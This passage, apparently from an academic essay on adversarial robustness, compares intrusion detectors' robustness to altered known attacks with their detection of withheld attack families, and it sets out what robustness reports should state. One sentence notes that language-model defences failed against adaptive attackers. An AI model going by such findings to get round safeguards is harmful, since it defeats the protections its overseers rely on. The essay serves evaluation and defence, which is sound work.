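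Under the strongest alterations, the four detectors still caught between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent of attack flows. Averaged over the six withheld families, detection was far lower:

| Detector | Withheld families detected |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

The gap between the two tests ranged from 24 points for the random forest to 72 for the transformer. For at least the first two detectors, a weak attack does not explain the gap. Both combine many decision trees, which makes it possible to compute exactly whether an allowed change escapes detection, and this computation confirmed their high scores.

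A perturbed flow starts from a known attack, keeps the features the attacker can't control and changes the others by a limited amount. A flow from a new attack family has no such starting point. A port scan, for example, is not an altered password-guessing attempt, and its flows can differ in every feature, including the victim's replies. The test on perturbed flows holds the distribution D fixed and lets the adversary replace x with a member of N(x), while the test on a new family changes D, because the original inputs are of a new kind. If message 8 were a new scam instead of a rewording of messages 5 and 6, no relation on the old mail would contain a pair leading to it, and h₂ would still let it through.

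The random forest caught almost 100 per cent of known attacks when they were unaltered and nearly as many when they were altered, so its lower score in the second test comes almost entirely from the missing family. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much an adversary's changes harm these detectors. The detectors also had only ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training for robustness would help or harm detection of new families.

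The sizes of the gaps also depend on the data. Each family counts equally in the average, although the largest has more than 170,000 flows and the smallest has 104. The difficulty of detecting a withheld family depends on which others remain in the training data. Two of the six families are floods of requests, one from a single source and the other from many, so withholding one leaves a similar family in the training data. A real new attack may have no similar family there, or may have one that is even more similar.

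Two further checks suggest that the pattern is not due to one particular split of the data. Zaro repeated the tests for three of the detectors, training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic, and found gaps of 29, 61 and 62 points. On a second collection of traffic, the gaps ranged from 16 to 68 points. But four detectors are too few to establish whether more robust detectors tend to be better at catching new families.

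In October 2025, researchers found a related weakness in language models. Defences that had scored well on fixed sets of attacks failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### What a robustness report should state

These experiments suggest that when the feasible set is unknown, a reader needs to know the relation, including the inputs from which the adversary starts. "Robust to feature changes" describes both the retrained version of Hidost that scored 70 and the one that scored 100, which differed by a rule about seven features. The reader also needs to know whether anyone checked that the changes preserve the true label.

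More search can reduce a score of 74.1 per cent to 7.2 per cent on the same allowed sets. A report should therefore name the attack, give the number of steps and restarts, and show whether accuracy was still falling when the search stopped. If a certificate or an exact search is available, as for the intrusion detectors built from decision trees, the report can state that the evaluation covers every allowed change.

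Readers also need to know whether the attackers adapted to the defence. An attack recorded against an older model may fail on a new one only because nobody redesigned it. A report of the experiment should say what the attackers knew, whether they could query the finished classifier, and whether anyone tried to design an attack against this defence. The attackers in the Android study knew the features but not the model, which is a reasonable assumption for some criminals, but others know more.

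Finally, the report should include results for attack types that the developer used for neither training nor tuning. It should list the accuracy against each type separately, because an average can hide a complete failure against one of them. It should also give the accuracy when the worst attack type is chosen for each input. If the classifier will be updated, the developer should repeat the older tests after each update. Results for new families of input belong on a separate line, because they test a change in D.

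For filter h₂, such a report would be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Relation | at most one edit, starting from any of messages 1 to 6 |
| Search | every allowed message checked |
| Adaptation | unnecessary, since the search is complete |
| Robust accuracy | 4/6 |
| Withheld type: rewording | 2/6 |
| Adversary may choose an edit or a rewording | 0 |

### The choice of withheld attacks

One objection to this advice is that the evaluator chooses the withheld types, so they are only another sample, limited to attacks the evaluator thought of. An evaluator who had not thought of rewordings would have withheld something else, and h₂ might have passed.

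The reply is correct, but the sample of attacks is very small. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as an average over a distribution of adversaries, and their benchmark gives its eight core attacks equal weight. If these eight were independent draws from the attacks a system will face, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 8 would give a margin of error of 48 percentage points, however many images the tester used. But the researchers selected the attacks for diversity and effectiveness, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random, so even this margin has no firm basis.

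Withheld attack types also become less useful with repeated testing. Once a benchmark is public, developers can compare many defences on it and keep whichever scores best, even if they never train on the test attacks. Using some attacks for tuning and others for the final test, as ImageNet-UA does, delays this problem but can't prevent it. It helps if someone other than the developer chooses the final attacks and replaces them from time to time.

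A tester can at least measure how much a conclusion depends on the choice of attacks by leaving out one attack type at a time. For the two ResNet-50 networks, leaving out the JPEG attack turns L2 training's lead of 3.9 points into a deficit of 0.2 points. A ranking that changes this easily is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

If an adversary can really carry out a withheld attack, a low score against it sets a low upper bound on robust accuracy under the true relation, however the evaluator chose the attack. A high score shows only that the classifier withstood that attack at that level of search. The 2.1 per cent accuracy under warping was therefore enough to refute a general claim of robustness for the L2-trained network, but the 48.2 per cent that its successor achieved with the penalty doesn't establish such a claim.
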